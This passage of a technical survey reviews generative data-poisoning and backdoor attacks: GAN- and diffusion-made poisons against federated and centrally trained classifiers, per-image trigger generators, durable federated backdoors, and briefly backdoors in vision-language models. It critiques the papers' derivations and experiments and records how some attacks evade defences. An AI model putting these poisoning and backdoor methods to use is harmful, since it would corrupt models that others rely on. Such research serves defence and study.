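which is 2.30 for the rejected image and 0.11 for the convincing one. It matches the stated aim of bringing $D$ close to 1 and the general formula for conditional GANs earlier in the same paper. The algorithm listing repeats the error, but the published images look more and more like real source images as training goes on, so the actual program probably used the correct form.

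The objective also trains the discriminator to accept real patches under the label "patches", because they are among the "other classes" and keep their label. The algorithm draws equally large batches of source images and other images, so with six equally common classes the discriminator receives five relabelled scratches for every real patch. An ideal generator would reproduce this mixture, so about one sixth of its output would be correctly labelled patches, which don't help the attacker. Liu and colleagues, however, describe the output as source-class images only.

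PoiCGAN describes its label flipping as automatic, but the attacker does it by hand in step 1. An ordinary GAN trained on scratches alone would produce much the same poison if the attacker then labeled every image "patches". PoiCGAN's design may make a difference, because a generator that learns scratches and patches under one label could blend their features. No experiment compares PoiCGAN with the simpler procedure.

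### The test on industrial images

Liu and colleagues used three datasets. Their victims were standard convolutional networks, and "clean accuracy" is the global model's accuracy without an attack.

| Dataset | Content | Training images | Test images | Victim | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsPLAD-fault | Power-line defects | 2,250 | 146 | ResNet-18 | 88.4% |
| NEU-CLS | Steel surface defects | 1,260 | 540 | LeNet-5 | 94.4% |
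| Kylberg | Material textures | 3,920 | 560 | ResNet-34 | 99.2% |

The federation had 20 clients, and the attacker controlled 8 of them (40%). In each of the 200 training rounds, the server used FedAvg on 10 clients. From round 50 onwards, the malicious clients trained only on poisoned samples, and they did not scale their updates.

These conditions favour the attacker. If the server draws the clients at random, half or more of the participants are malicious in about a third of rounds. The all-poison rule helps the attacker even more. If NEU-CLS is divided equally, each client has 63 images, including about 10 of each class. In an average round, the six honest clients contribute about 63 correctly labelled scratches. If each of the four malicious clients replaces its 63 images with fakes, they contribute 252 samples labelled "patches", most of which look like scratches. Among the images that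 look like scratches, the wrong label then outnumbers the right one by more than three to one.

Across the three datasets, PoiCGAN's attack success rate averaged 83.97% and main-task accuracy averaged 85.13%. The abstract mistakenly presents the 83.97% success rate as PoiCGAN's gain over the baseline attacks. The gain reported in the results is 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points, which puts the baselines' average success rates between about 53% and 68%. The abstract also reports an 8.87% loss in main-task accuracy, which is the percentage-point drop from the average clean accuracy of 94.0% to 85.13%.

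Part of that loss comes from the misclassifications the attack is meant to cause. Each class makes up a sixth of the NEU-CLS test set, so misclassifying 84% of one class lowers overall accuracy by up to 14 points. A server that checks only overall accuracy may accept such a drop, but one that checks each class separately would detect the sharp fall in accuracy on that class.

The three baselines were a label-flipping attack, a model-poisoning attack that alternates between malicious and honest training goals, and an attack that picks the easiest target class. They lowered accuracy by more than 20.1 points on average. Liu and colleagues say that the baselines kept their original configurations unless otherwise specified, so it is unclear whether the baselines' malicious clients trained only on poisoned data, as PoiCGAN's did. A label-flipping client that relabels only its own scratch images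 would supply about 42 mislabelled images per round in the NEU-CLS example, a sixth of PoiCGAN's 252. In that case, PoiCGAN's advantage could come from the amount of poisoned data.

Liu and colleagues cite PoisonGAN and VagueGAN but did not test either. Their test sets are also small. On steel and textures, the success rates they report against defences all differ by multiples of five percentage points, which suggests that each rate was measured on about 20 images.

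On InsPLAD, increasing the share of malicious clients raised the attack's success rate and slightly lowered accuracy. On NEU-CLS, scaling the updates also raised the success rate, but accuracy dropped sharply, and Liu and colleagues recommend not scaling. With four attackers among ten participants, the honest updates dilute the malicious ones only a little, so scaling has little to offset.

### Why longer GAN training can weaken the attack

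Training PoiCGAN's generator for longer doesn't always make the attack more successful. Liu and colleagues varied the number of GAN training rounds on the Kylberg textures and found that main-task accuracy tended to rise with more rounds, while the attack success rate rose and then fell. They chose 200 rounds, which gave a success rate of 80% and an accuracy close to 90%.

The rise occurs because the generated images have hardly any features of the source class after very little training. Learning to label such images "patches" teaches a victim model nothing about real scratches, and the poor images lower its accuracy on everything else.

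Liu and colleagues attribute the later fall to conflict between malicious and honest clients. Near-perfect scratch images labelled "patches" are in effect what ordinary label flipping would produce. Honest clients hold almost identical images with the correct label, so the two groups train the global model toward different labels for nearly the same inputs. Slightly imperfect images avoid some of this conflict, but they must still resemble real scratches closely enough that the model learns to misclassify those too, since the success rate is measured on real source images.

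The explanation is plausible, but other causes could produce the same curve. The generator might undergo mode collapse late in training and produce less varied poison. It might also learn to produce images that look more like the target class, which the discriminator accepts under the same label. The result could also be due to chance, because it comes from one dataset, and if the success rate was measured on 20 images, each image changes it by five percentage points.

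The rise in accuracy is not fully independent evidence either, because a weaker attack leaves the model classifying more source images correctly, which also raises main-task accuracy. A direct test would replace PoiCGAN's fakes with the same number of relabeled real source images and check whether a well-trained generator's success rate approaches the rate these images achieve. If the explanation is right, the two rates should be about equal, and the half-trained generator's should be higher than both.

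### What each attacker needs

VagueGAN and PoiCGAN train their generators on the malicious clients' own data, whereas PoisonGAN's generator learns from the global model. Attackers using VagueGAN or PoiCGAN can therefore prepare poisoned data before the server selects them, and the attack's success doesn't undermine the generator's training. However, these attackers need real data to start with.

| | PoisonGAN | VagueGAN | PoiCGAN |
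|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | One chosen error, or a backdoor | Lower overall accuracy | One chosen error |
| Real images needed | None of the imitated class | The client's own dataset | Some of the source class and of other classes |
| Needs an accurate global model | Yes | No | No |
| Labels | Wrong for label flipping | Correct-looking | Wrong |

This requirement weakens the case for PoiCGAN's generator. An attacker with no scratch images can't train it, and one with plenty can relabel them directly. The generator is useful when the attacker has a few source images and wants many more, or if imperfect fakes do work better than relabelled originals. Liu and colleagues say that a small number of samples is enough. If NEU-CLS were divided equally, one client would have about 10 scratch images and eight clients together would have about 84, which is very few for training a GAN.

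PoiCGAN's attacker also knows more than its method uses. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the server's aggregation rule and any defences, and can read and change everything on the compromised clients, but has no influence over the server or honest clients. The GAN's training does not depend on the aggregation rule or the defences, so an attacker without that knowledge could run the same generator, although it would have less information for choosing how long to train the generator or whether to scale its updates.

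Controlling enough clients is probably the harder condition to meet. In a federation of 20 manufacturers, a 40% share means compromising eight companies or persuading them to cooperate. The lowest share in the VagueGAN experiments was 3 clients out of 60, which seems much more feasible, but VagueGAN attacks overall accuracy, so the attacker can't choose which errors the model makes.

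## Diffusion models as sources of poisoned samples

VagueGAN's samples tend to resemble one another, which makes the malicious clients' updates suspiciously similar. Four of the five researchers who developed it have since switched to a diffusion model, expecting more varied samples. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) has each malicious client train a small diffusion model on its own images and use the output to lower the global model's accuracy. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal et al., 2024) starts from an existing pretrained diffusion model and steers it towards images that cause a centrally trained classifier to misclassify one chosen picture.

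### The poisoning vector

In an attack with the Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model (PCDM), the attacker controls the data on some clients but not the training procedure. As in VagueGAN, the malicious clients replace their own images with generated ones and keep the original labels. PCDM did slightly more damage than VagueGAN in most of the published tests.

An ordinary diffusion model mixes an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ according to

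$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the amount of noise added at step $i$ and $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the fraction of the original signal left after $t$ steps. PCDM adds a random vector $v$, which a function $r$ reshapes to the image's dimensions. If $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network that predicts the noise, each generation step is

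$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t + r(v) - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t + r(v),\, t)\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

where $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a little fresh noise.

The numbers in the vector $v$ have a mean $\mu_v$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_v$. The mean sets how far the generated images shift away from real ones, and the standard deviation sets how much that shift varies. Suppose a pixel in a generated image of the digit 7 would normally have a brightness of 0.4, and each unit of $v$ raises it by 0.04. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, the pixel always has a brightness of 0.6. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, its brightness usually falls between 0.56 and 0.64.

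Based on tests with Fashion-MNIST, Sun and colleagues recommend drawing the vector with a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 1. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, so adding 5 directly would swamp the image, but the vector first passes through a convolutional layer, which presumably scales it down. The paper also calls the vector "global", but the published procedure doesn't specify whether a client draws it once or draws a new one for each image. If the client reuses one vector, the standard deviation adds no variation between images.

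### Fewer, larger steps

A standard diffusion model takes about 1,000 small steps, with $\beta$ rising gradually to 0.02. PCDM's "jumping" schedule multiplies the noise at each step and cuts the number of steps to match. The steps together must bring $\bar\alpha$ close to zero, so that the model can start generating from pure noise. Sun and colleagues require its logarithm to reach about −5. With $\beta = 0.1$ at every step, they calculate

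$$\ln(1-0.1) \approx -0.105, \qquad \hat T \approx \frac{5}{0.105} \approx 48,$$

so about 48 steps replace 1,000.

The paper's calculation takes the square root of each factor $1-\beta$ for 1,000 steps, which gives −5, but mistakenly leaves the root out for 48 steps. Without the root, the standard schedule reaches about −10, which takes about 95 steps to match. The paper's rule that the number of steps should fall in proportion to the rise in noise gives 100. The corrected schedule therefore still needs only about a tenth as many steps as the standard one. After 48 steps, about 8% of the original signal remains, compared with 0.7% under the standard schedule. Most of the experiments use only 20 steps, which would need a $\beta$ of about 0.22 to reach even −5 without the root.

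Large steps leave the images degraded because the network is trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of all plausible answers. Suppose a noisy pixel at the edge of a 7 is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). The best prediction is 0.5, a grey that appears in neither possible original. With 1,000 steps, the pixel moves only slightly towards grey before the network makes a new prediction, and it can settle on black or white as its neighbours become clearer. With 20 steps, the network has few chances to correct the pixel, so some of the grey remains, adding to the blur and noise that are useful to this attacker.

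In the published formulas, the vector shrinks along with the image as the noise increases during training, but it enters at full size at every step of generation. The network therefore receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, which may be another source of degradation.

Training PCDM and generating 3,000 images took 174 seconds on MNIST and 211 on CIFAR-10, compared with 156 and 189 for VagueGAN and 1,126 and 1,445 for a standard diffusion model. The standard model is slow partly because it generates images with all 1,000 steps. Faster samplers can produce good images from the same kind of model in a few dozen steps, so an attacker could probably save most of that time without PCDM's schedule.

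All these timings come from an A100, a data-centre processor far more powerful than the cameras and sensors Sun and colleagues have in mind. For weaker devices, they suggest training the model on a powerful server and distributing it to the clients. This contradicts their assumption that malicious clients use no outside resources.

### What the "theoretical guarantees" cover

Sun and colleagues claim theoretical guarantees on the attack's performance, but their derivations concern only the diffusion process and the images it generates. They also claim to prove that the vector leaves the noising process unchanged. In the proof, they assume that each noising step is independent of the vector, which is what they need to show. Their published training formula also adds the vector to the clean image before adding noise, so the process starts from a different image.

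Another derivation uses Bayes' rule to split the direction in which the model denoises an image:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid v) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(v \mid x_t).$$

The paper calls the last term the "adversarial gradient". The equation includes no classifier or measure of harm, and it would also hold if $v$ were a class label or any other input.

The roles of the mean and the spread come from a Taylor approximation around $v = 0$. If $x$ is the image without the vector, $x^p$ the image with it and $u$ a list of standard normal random numbers, the paper arrives at

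$$x^p \approx x + \nabla_v x^p \cdot \mu_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_v^2\, u^{\top} H u,$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. The spread appears only in the last term. But putting $v = \mu_v + \sigma_v u$ into the approximation also gives a first-order term, $\sigma_v \nabla_v x^p \cdot u$, which the paper drops. In the example of the 7, brightness rises in a straight line with $v$, so $H = 0$ and the formula predicts exactly 0.6 for every image. The actual values vary because of the missing term. The approximation also works best for small vectors, and a mean of 5 may not be small.

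These results describe, at best, how the vector shifts the generated samples, and they don't bound the global model's loss of accuracy. To prove damage, one would have to trace the effect of the shifted images through the client's training, then through averaging with honest updates, to errors on clean test images. Sun and colleagues formulate the attacker's problem as lowering accuracy as much as possible while keeping the updates below a detection threshold, but they don't solve it. PCDM's training loss measures how accurately the model predicts noise and involves no victim classifier, so the attacker has to find harmful settings by trial and error.

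The case for the vector therefore rests on experiments. Images from a standard diffusion model did little harm on the simpler datasets, and adding the vector to PCDM increased the damage, especially on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the standard model's images also lowered accuracy, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the small amount of data on each client. Their 100 clients split 50,000 training images, so each has about 500, or five for each of the 100 classes. A diffusion model can hardly learn what a class looks like from five images. As with VagueGAN, some of the damage on this dataset may come from the loss of real images.

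### Gradient matching

The guided-diffusion attack uses the victim's training much more directly. It builds on gradient matching, which *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced for targeted clean-label attacks. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a particular photograph of an otter "dog". A person checking the labels would notice if the attacker added that photograph to the training data with the wrong label, so the attacker instead slightly alters photographs of dogs, which keep the label "dog". The attacker chooses the alterations so that training on the dog photographs changes the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled otter would.

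Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the otter with the label "dog", and $g_p$ the total gradient from the altered dog photographs. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

For a model with only two weights, let $g_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. If an unaltered dog photograph has the gradient $(0.8, -0.6)$, its cosine with $g_t$ is 0, and a small training step on it has almost no effect on how the model classifies the otter. If the alteration changes the gradient to $(0.3, 0.4)$, the cosine is 1. Each step on the dog photograph then also moves the model toward classifying the otter as a dog, at half the rate of a step on the mislabelled otter.

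The attacker avoids most of the computation in the two-level problem by holding the weights of one trained surrogate fixed and comparing gradients there, without simulating the victim's training. Each improvement still requires differentiating the weight gradient with respect to the pixels, which Yang and colleagues avoided, but automatic differentiation can compute this. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the optimisation takes about as much computation as one training pass over the dataset, compared with nearly 9,000 passes for MetaPoison, an earlier attack that differentiates through several training steps.

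The attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, though ideally they would match at every set the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues show that the victim's ordinary training also lowers the loss on the attacker's target if the two gradients stay sufficiently aligned and the training steps are small enough. Unlike PCDM's derivations, this conditional result concerns the victim's behaviour. They also compromised a ResNet-34 trained from scratch on ImageNet by altering 0.1% of the images, changing no pixel by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

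### Steering a pretrained model towards poison

In *Witches' Brew*, the attacker starts from real images of the poison class, which is "dog" in the example. Later research found that some starting images make much more effective poison than others, but an attacker who picks from a dataset can only choose among the images it contains. Souri and colleagues generate the starting images instead, in three stages:

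1. A pretrained diffusion model generates images of dogs. At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished image and calculates two losses on it. One measures how confidently a classifier recognises a dog, and the other is a gradient-matching loss. The program uses both to steer the next step.
2. An existing attack, such as *Witches' Brew*, perturbs the pixels of each generated image within a fixed limit.
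3. The attacker keeps the images with the lowest poisoning loss and puts them in place of randomly chosen images of the same class.

The steering in stage 1 changes the predicted noise:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell(\hat x_0),$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the estimate of the finished image, $\ell$ is the guiding loss and $s(t)$ sets the strength of the guidance. Because the sampler removes the predicted noise, adding the gradient of the loss moves the image towards a lower loss. The estimate $\hat x_0$ is useful because ordinary classifiers can read it, so the attacker needs no classifier trained on noisy images. Souri and colleagues give the poisoning loss very little weight, since stronger guidance could turn the dog into an otter. For ImageNet, they use a diffusion model that has its own classifier guidance.

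Starting from generated images helps an attacker because a pixel limit is a poor measure of what a person would find suspicious. A limit of 16 brightness levels doesn't allow a pale dog on grass to become a dark, wet dog beside a river, but a diffusion model can generate the dark dog directly, and it still looks like a dog. In the published examples, generated birds take on the colours of the target image but remain birds. The pixel limit then applies only to changes made after generation, so this attacker has more freedom than one who starts from a real photograph under the same nominal limit. This freedom is realistic for someone who uploads their own images to the web.

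The attack's success still depends heavily on how much each pixel may be changed. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 70% at a limit of 16 levels, 40% at 12 and 10% at 8. *Witches' Brew*, which starts from real images, reached 20% at 16 levels and failed at the lower limits.

Generated images also strengthened other attacks. With 200 poisoned images, using generated images raised the success rate of Bullseye Polytope, an attack that surrounds the target in feature space, from 20% to 60%. This supports the claim that the starting images matter. But stage 3 selects the best results from a larger collection, and no published experiment separates the benefit of that selection from that of guidance.

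To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked people to classify 500 generated images and 500 real ones from CIFAR-10. The participants chose the intended label for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones. The classifier's guidance may explain the difference, because it favours images that are easy to recognise. The participants saw the generated images before the pixel perturbation, so the test doesn't show how the finished poison looks to people.

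### Success with few poisoned images

The main tests used ResNet-18 victim models trained from scratch and limited pixel changes to 16 levels. The rates below are the shares of targets that received the attacker's chosen label.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of training set | *Witches' Brew* | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0.05% | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.1% | 20% | 70% |
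| ImageNet | 50 | 0.004% | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.008% | 20% | 80% |

With 50 poisoned images, the CIFAR-10 victim's overall accuracy was 92.16%, compared with 92.08% for a clean model.

Each rate is an average over only ten randomly chosen pairs of target image and poison class. If each pair counts as one success or failure, seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Guided diffusion did better in every comparison with *Witches' Brew*, so the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Souri and colleagues presented the work as a poster at an ICML 2024 workshop.

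Testing an attack on random targets can give misleading results, even when the test is large. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, trying to make the victim model classify each plane as each of the other nine classes with a poison budget of 1%. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely between image-class pairs. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of pairs and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44%. Images that a clean model classified correctly throughout its training were generally harder to attack.

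Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an attack by its hardest targets. This standard suits an attacker who needs one particular photograph misclassified, but an attacker who can choose among several would pick an easy one, so even the average success rate understates their chances. Xu and colleagues tested three older attacks but not guided diffusion, so it is still unclear whether generated images help with hard targets or mainly add successes on easy ones.

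The same method can plant a backdoor. The attacker replaces the loss on one target image with the average loss on images carrying a trigger patch. The patch never appears in the training data. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, guided diffusion reached an attack success rate of 47.71%, compared with 29.11% for Sleeper Agent, the gradient-matching backdoor it builds on. With 100 poisoned ImageNet images, the rates were 14% for guided diffusion and 3.5% for Sleeper Agent.

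Souri and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their attacks bypass all seven defences they tested. Spectral Signatures, a filter that removes training samples with unusual internal features, cut the backdoor's success rate from 47.71% to 16.21% and lowered the model's accuracy by about two points. It was weaker against the targeted attack, reducing the success rate from 70% to 50%. Mixup, which trains on blends of images, reduced that rate to 40% and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

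### Cost, knowledge and goals

PCDM requires control of clients, while guided diffusion requires detailed knowledge of the victim and its data.

| | PCDM | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lower overall accuracy | One chosen error, or a backdoor |
| Victim | Federated model | Centrally trained model |
| Control | 5% to 30% of clients in the main tests | 25 to 100 training images in the main tests |
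| Knowledge | The malicious clients' own data | The victim's architecture and most or all of its training data |
| Models needed | A small diffusion model trained by the client | A pretrained diffusion model and a surrogate classifier |
| Reported computation | About 3 minutes for 3,000 MNIST images on one A100 | One RTX A5000; no running time given |

Guided diffusion takes far fewer resources if a suitable diffusion model already exists. Public models were available for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For other data, the attacker would have to train one. This requires a large part of the victim's dataset, and Souri and colleagues describe it as expensive. Guided generation is also slow, and the attacker discards many of the results.

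Knowing the victim's architecture helps the attacker considerably. When the attacker inserted 100 CIFAR-10 images, poison made with a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded 52.5% of the time against the similar ResNet-34 but only 13.75% against MobileNet-V2. *Witches' Brew* reached 35% and 0% in the same tests.

A malicious federated client already has the global model, so it could use guided diffusion to make clean-label poisoned samples for that model. However, it would lack the other clients' data for training the diffusion model, and averaging its update with theirs would dilute the poison's effect. Neither paper tests this combination.

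### Attacks since 2024

Newer attacks have extended guided diffusion to models that describe images or answer questions about them. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such a model mention a dog, for example, when it is shown a picture of people with a trigger added. Because a class label contains too little information about what these models learn from an image, the attack compares features instead of matching gradients. It uses CLIP as a surrogate and partly noises a clean image. While the diffusion model removes the noise, guidance pulls the image's features towards those of a picture containing the trigger and towards the text that describes that picture. A mask confines the changes to the most important part of the image, and the attack leaves the original caption unchanged.

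Guo and colleagues report success rates above 80% on four vision-language models. The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture, so the attack is more practical than one that requires a closely matched surrogate.

Souri and colleagues asked whether a general-purpose text-to-image model could replace one trained on the victim's data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses such a model, Stable Diffusion, to target people who enlarge their training sets with generated images. The attacker hides a trigger in the compressed code from which the model builds an image.

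Those people are also exposed if the diffusion model itself is malicious. In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a compromised model produces images that match the user's request, but those of one class contain a hidden trigger, and a classifier trained on them acquires the backdoor. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) tests similar attacks on ResNet-50 classifiers, using an 8 × 8 pixel magenta square as the trigger so that software can easily count how often it appears. In one version, a request for one class returns images of another class with the square added. In a clean-label version, the images show the class the user asked for, so someone who inspects them may not become suspicious. In these cases, the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's training set, because the victim generates the poisoned images.

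## Generated backdoors in images and text

The backdoors researchers have planted with guided diffusion respond to a patch that is the same on every image. An attacker can print such a patch on a sticker, but a defender who reconstructs it can paste it onto clean images and see whether the model's answers change. Since 2020, researchers have trained generators that compute a different trigger for each image. Attacks on text use language models in a similar way, and the trigger can be a style of writing.

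### A trigger for each image

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes an early trigger generator, the Backdoor Generating Network. It works like a GAN in which the target model replaces the discriminator. The generator turns random noise into triggers and trains jointly with the target model, which learns to respond to them. The triggers vary, but they don't depend on the image they are added to.

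Later generators take the image as input. Let $f_w$ be the classifier, $G_\xi$ the generator and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. The joint objective is

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\alpha\, L(f_w(x),\, y) + \beta\, L(f_w(x + G_\xi(x)),\, y_t)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The first term keeps the classifier correct on clean images. The second trains it to give the attacker's label to the same images after the generator has altered them. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms, and the generator may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

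Small changes to many pixels can change a classifier's output more than large changes to a few. Suppose a toy classifier multiplies each of 784 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and labels the image a 7 if the total is positive. A patch that changes nine pixels by the full range of 1 shifts the total by at most 0.9. Changing every pixel by 0.05, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the total by up to 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92.

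Nobody has poisoned this toy classifier, so it has no backdoor. Researchers call small, computed changes that make an ordinary model err adversarial examples, and an attacker who can produce them doesn't need to tamper with training. A high attack success rate for a generated trigger is therefore evidence of poisoning only if the same trigger fails on a clean model. This comparison matters much more for the federated attacks below than for a white square in the corner, which an ordinary model ignores.

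### Triggers that work on only one image

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, assume an attacker who trains the whole model and then supplies it to a customer. Their generator is an autoencoder that draws a pattern $g(x)$ for each image $x$. A mask $m$ sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel:

$$\mathcal{B}(x, g(x)) = x \odot (1 - m) + g(x) \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. During training, the program shows each image to the classifier in one of three ways:

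1. In 80% of cases, the image is unchanged and has its correct label.
2. In 10%, the image carries its own trigger and the attacker's label.
3. In 10%, the image carries a trigger computed for a different image, and keeps its correct label.

The third case trains the classifier to ignore a trigger on the wrong image, so a defender who recovers one trigger can't confirm it by testing it on other images. Another loss, $\|x - x'\| / \|g(x) - g(x')\|$, penalizes similar triggers for different images. If two images are a distance of 10 apart, the loss is 100 when their triggers are 0.1 apart and 2 when they are 5 apart. Without this loss, the generator produces the same pattern for every image.

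Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. The last column gives the share of images that the model still classified correctly when they carried another image's trigger.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
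| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

On CIFAR-10, applying a trigger made for a different image lowered accuracy by about 6.5 points, so the triggers are not perfectly tied to their images. They were still specific enough to defeat Neural Cleanse. This detector searches for one small pattern that makes the model assign any image to a given class, and no such pattern existed.

A generated trigger is less convenient than a sticker, which anyone can wear, because the attacker must run the generator on the exact image that the classifier will see. The attacker here also trains the entire model, whereas a malicious client in federated learning contributes only one of the updates that are averaged.

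### IBA, with one malicious client in 200

*IBA* (Irreversible Backdoor Attack; Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) adapted the idea to federated learning. In the first phase, the malicious client sends the server honest updates while it trains a generator against its own copy of the model. The second phase starts once the generated triggers fool this copy on 85% of images. The client then trains its local model on the joint objective, with equal weight on clean and triggered images, and uploads the result. It occasionally updates the generator because the global model keeps changing.

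The client can also keep the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model, so that its update is not conspicuously large. Another option is to change only the weights that training on clean data rarely changes, so that honest clients are slow to overwrite them.

In the main experiments, the server drew 10 of 200 clients per round, and a single malicious client (0.5% of the total) took part in every tenth round. With random selection, that client would take part once every 20 rounds on average. The table shows the results under FedAvg.

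| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.74% | 98.11% | 99.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.71% | 84.49% | 87.13% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65.15% | 64.36% | 94.19% |

The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet runs started from models with 77.68% and 63.35% accuracy. This helps an attacker because honest updates are smaller late in training. When the attacker instead controlled a fixed share of all clients, Nguyen and colleagues found that 2.5% was enough for a success rate above 85% on CIFAR-10. Larger shares raised the success rate but gradually lowered accuracy.

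The claim that people can't see the triggers is doubtful. The generator can at first change each pixel by up to 0.3, and this limit shrinks by 0.1% per round towards 0.05. It would take about 1,790 rounds to reach 0.05, but most experiments ran for 500. After 400 rounds the limit would still be about 0.20, a fifth of the range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Nguyen and colleagues write that changes to MNIST digits are usually invisible below 0.01. The triggers may have been fainter than the limit allowed, but the published settings don't ensure that.

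#### After the attacker leaves

The most striking result is the attack's durability. The malicious client stopped taking part after round 200 on MNIST and round 400 on CIFAR-10, while honest clients kept training. The baseline is DBA, an older attack in which four malicious clients each train on one piece of a fixed trigger.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate when the attacker leaves | 100 rounds later | 250 rounds later |
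|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | IBA | 99.94% | 99.52% | 99.08% |
| MNIST | DBA | 99.70% | 91.44% | 38.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | IBA | 87.51% | 85.32% | 83.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | DBA | 69.63% | 63.59% | 42.55% |

In a longer MNIST test, the success rate barely changed for more than 1,000 rounds. Unlike DBA, IBA restricted its changes to rarely updated weights in the comparison above, which could explain part of the gap. But when Nguyen and colleagues combined DBA with Neurotoxin, an existing method for hiding a backdoor in such weights, the backdoor still faded after the attackers left.

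Another explanation is that honest training had little to erase. Before IBA poisons anything, its triggers must fool the client's honestly trained model on 85% of images. On CIFAR-10, the final success rate under FedAvg was 87.13%, only two points higher. Nguyen and colleagues report a 9.52% success rate on CIFAR-10 without an attack, which is about chance for ten classes, so that test almost certainly did not use the trained generator. Applying the trained generator to a clean global model, before and after 250 more rounds of honest training, would show how much of the "irreversible" backdoor comes from poisoning.

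Tests with defences suggest that poisoning contributes to the attack's success in some settings. Under Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to the others, IBA's success rate fell to 14.13% on MNIST and 27.07% on CIFAR-10. If the triggers fooled every clean model, excluding poisoned updates could not have lowered the rate. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the drop to the global model fluctuating too much under Krum for the generator to keep up.

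*BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark by another group, tested IBA in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models with one another instead of sending them to a server. IBA reached a success rate of at least 50% in 75% of the combinations of defence, dataset and data distribution. Neurotoxin, which doesn't optimise its trigger, reached that rate in 21%. On CIFAR-10, IBA's success rate exceeded 67.7% against every defence. On traffic signs with IID data, six defences, including FLAME, kept its success rate below 10%.

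The trigger failed on traffic signs when the defences worked, so it needed poisoned models there, but it may not have needed them on CIFAR-10. *BackDFL* attributes the difference in results to CIFAR-10's narrower margins between classes, which would also make an unpoisoned model easier to fool.

### Bad-PFL and personalised models

When clients' data differ greatly, one global model may suit none of them well, so in personalised federated learning each client keeps its own version. Some methods train a complete private model that stays close to the global one. Others share most layers and keep the rest private. FedRep, for example, shares the layers that extract features from an image and lets each client train its own final classification layer. FedBN keeps private only the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network.

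Private layers block many older backdoors. Fan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Bad-PFL* that Neurotoxin succeeded on only 28.41% of CIFAR-10 images under FedRep. When the researchers trained only the private layers on some triggered images, the rate rose to 98.72%, which shows that the shared layers contained the backdoor. An attacker can't train the private layers on an honest client's device.

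*Bad-PFL* avoids the problem by using a trigger that honest clients' models already respond to. If the attacker wants images classified as aeroplanes, the trigger imitates whatever the model uses to recognise aeroplanes, and every client that trains on photographs of aeroplanes strengthens it. The altered image is

$$x + \underbrace{\epsilon\, G(x)}_{\text{features of the target class}} + \underbrace{\sigma\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x),\, y)\big)}_{\text{noise against the true class}}.$$

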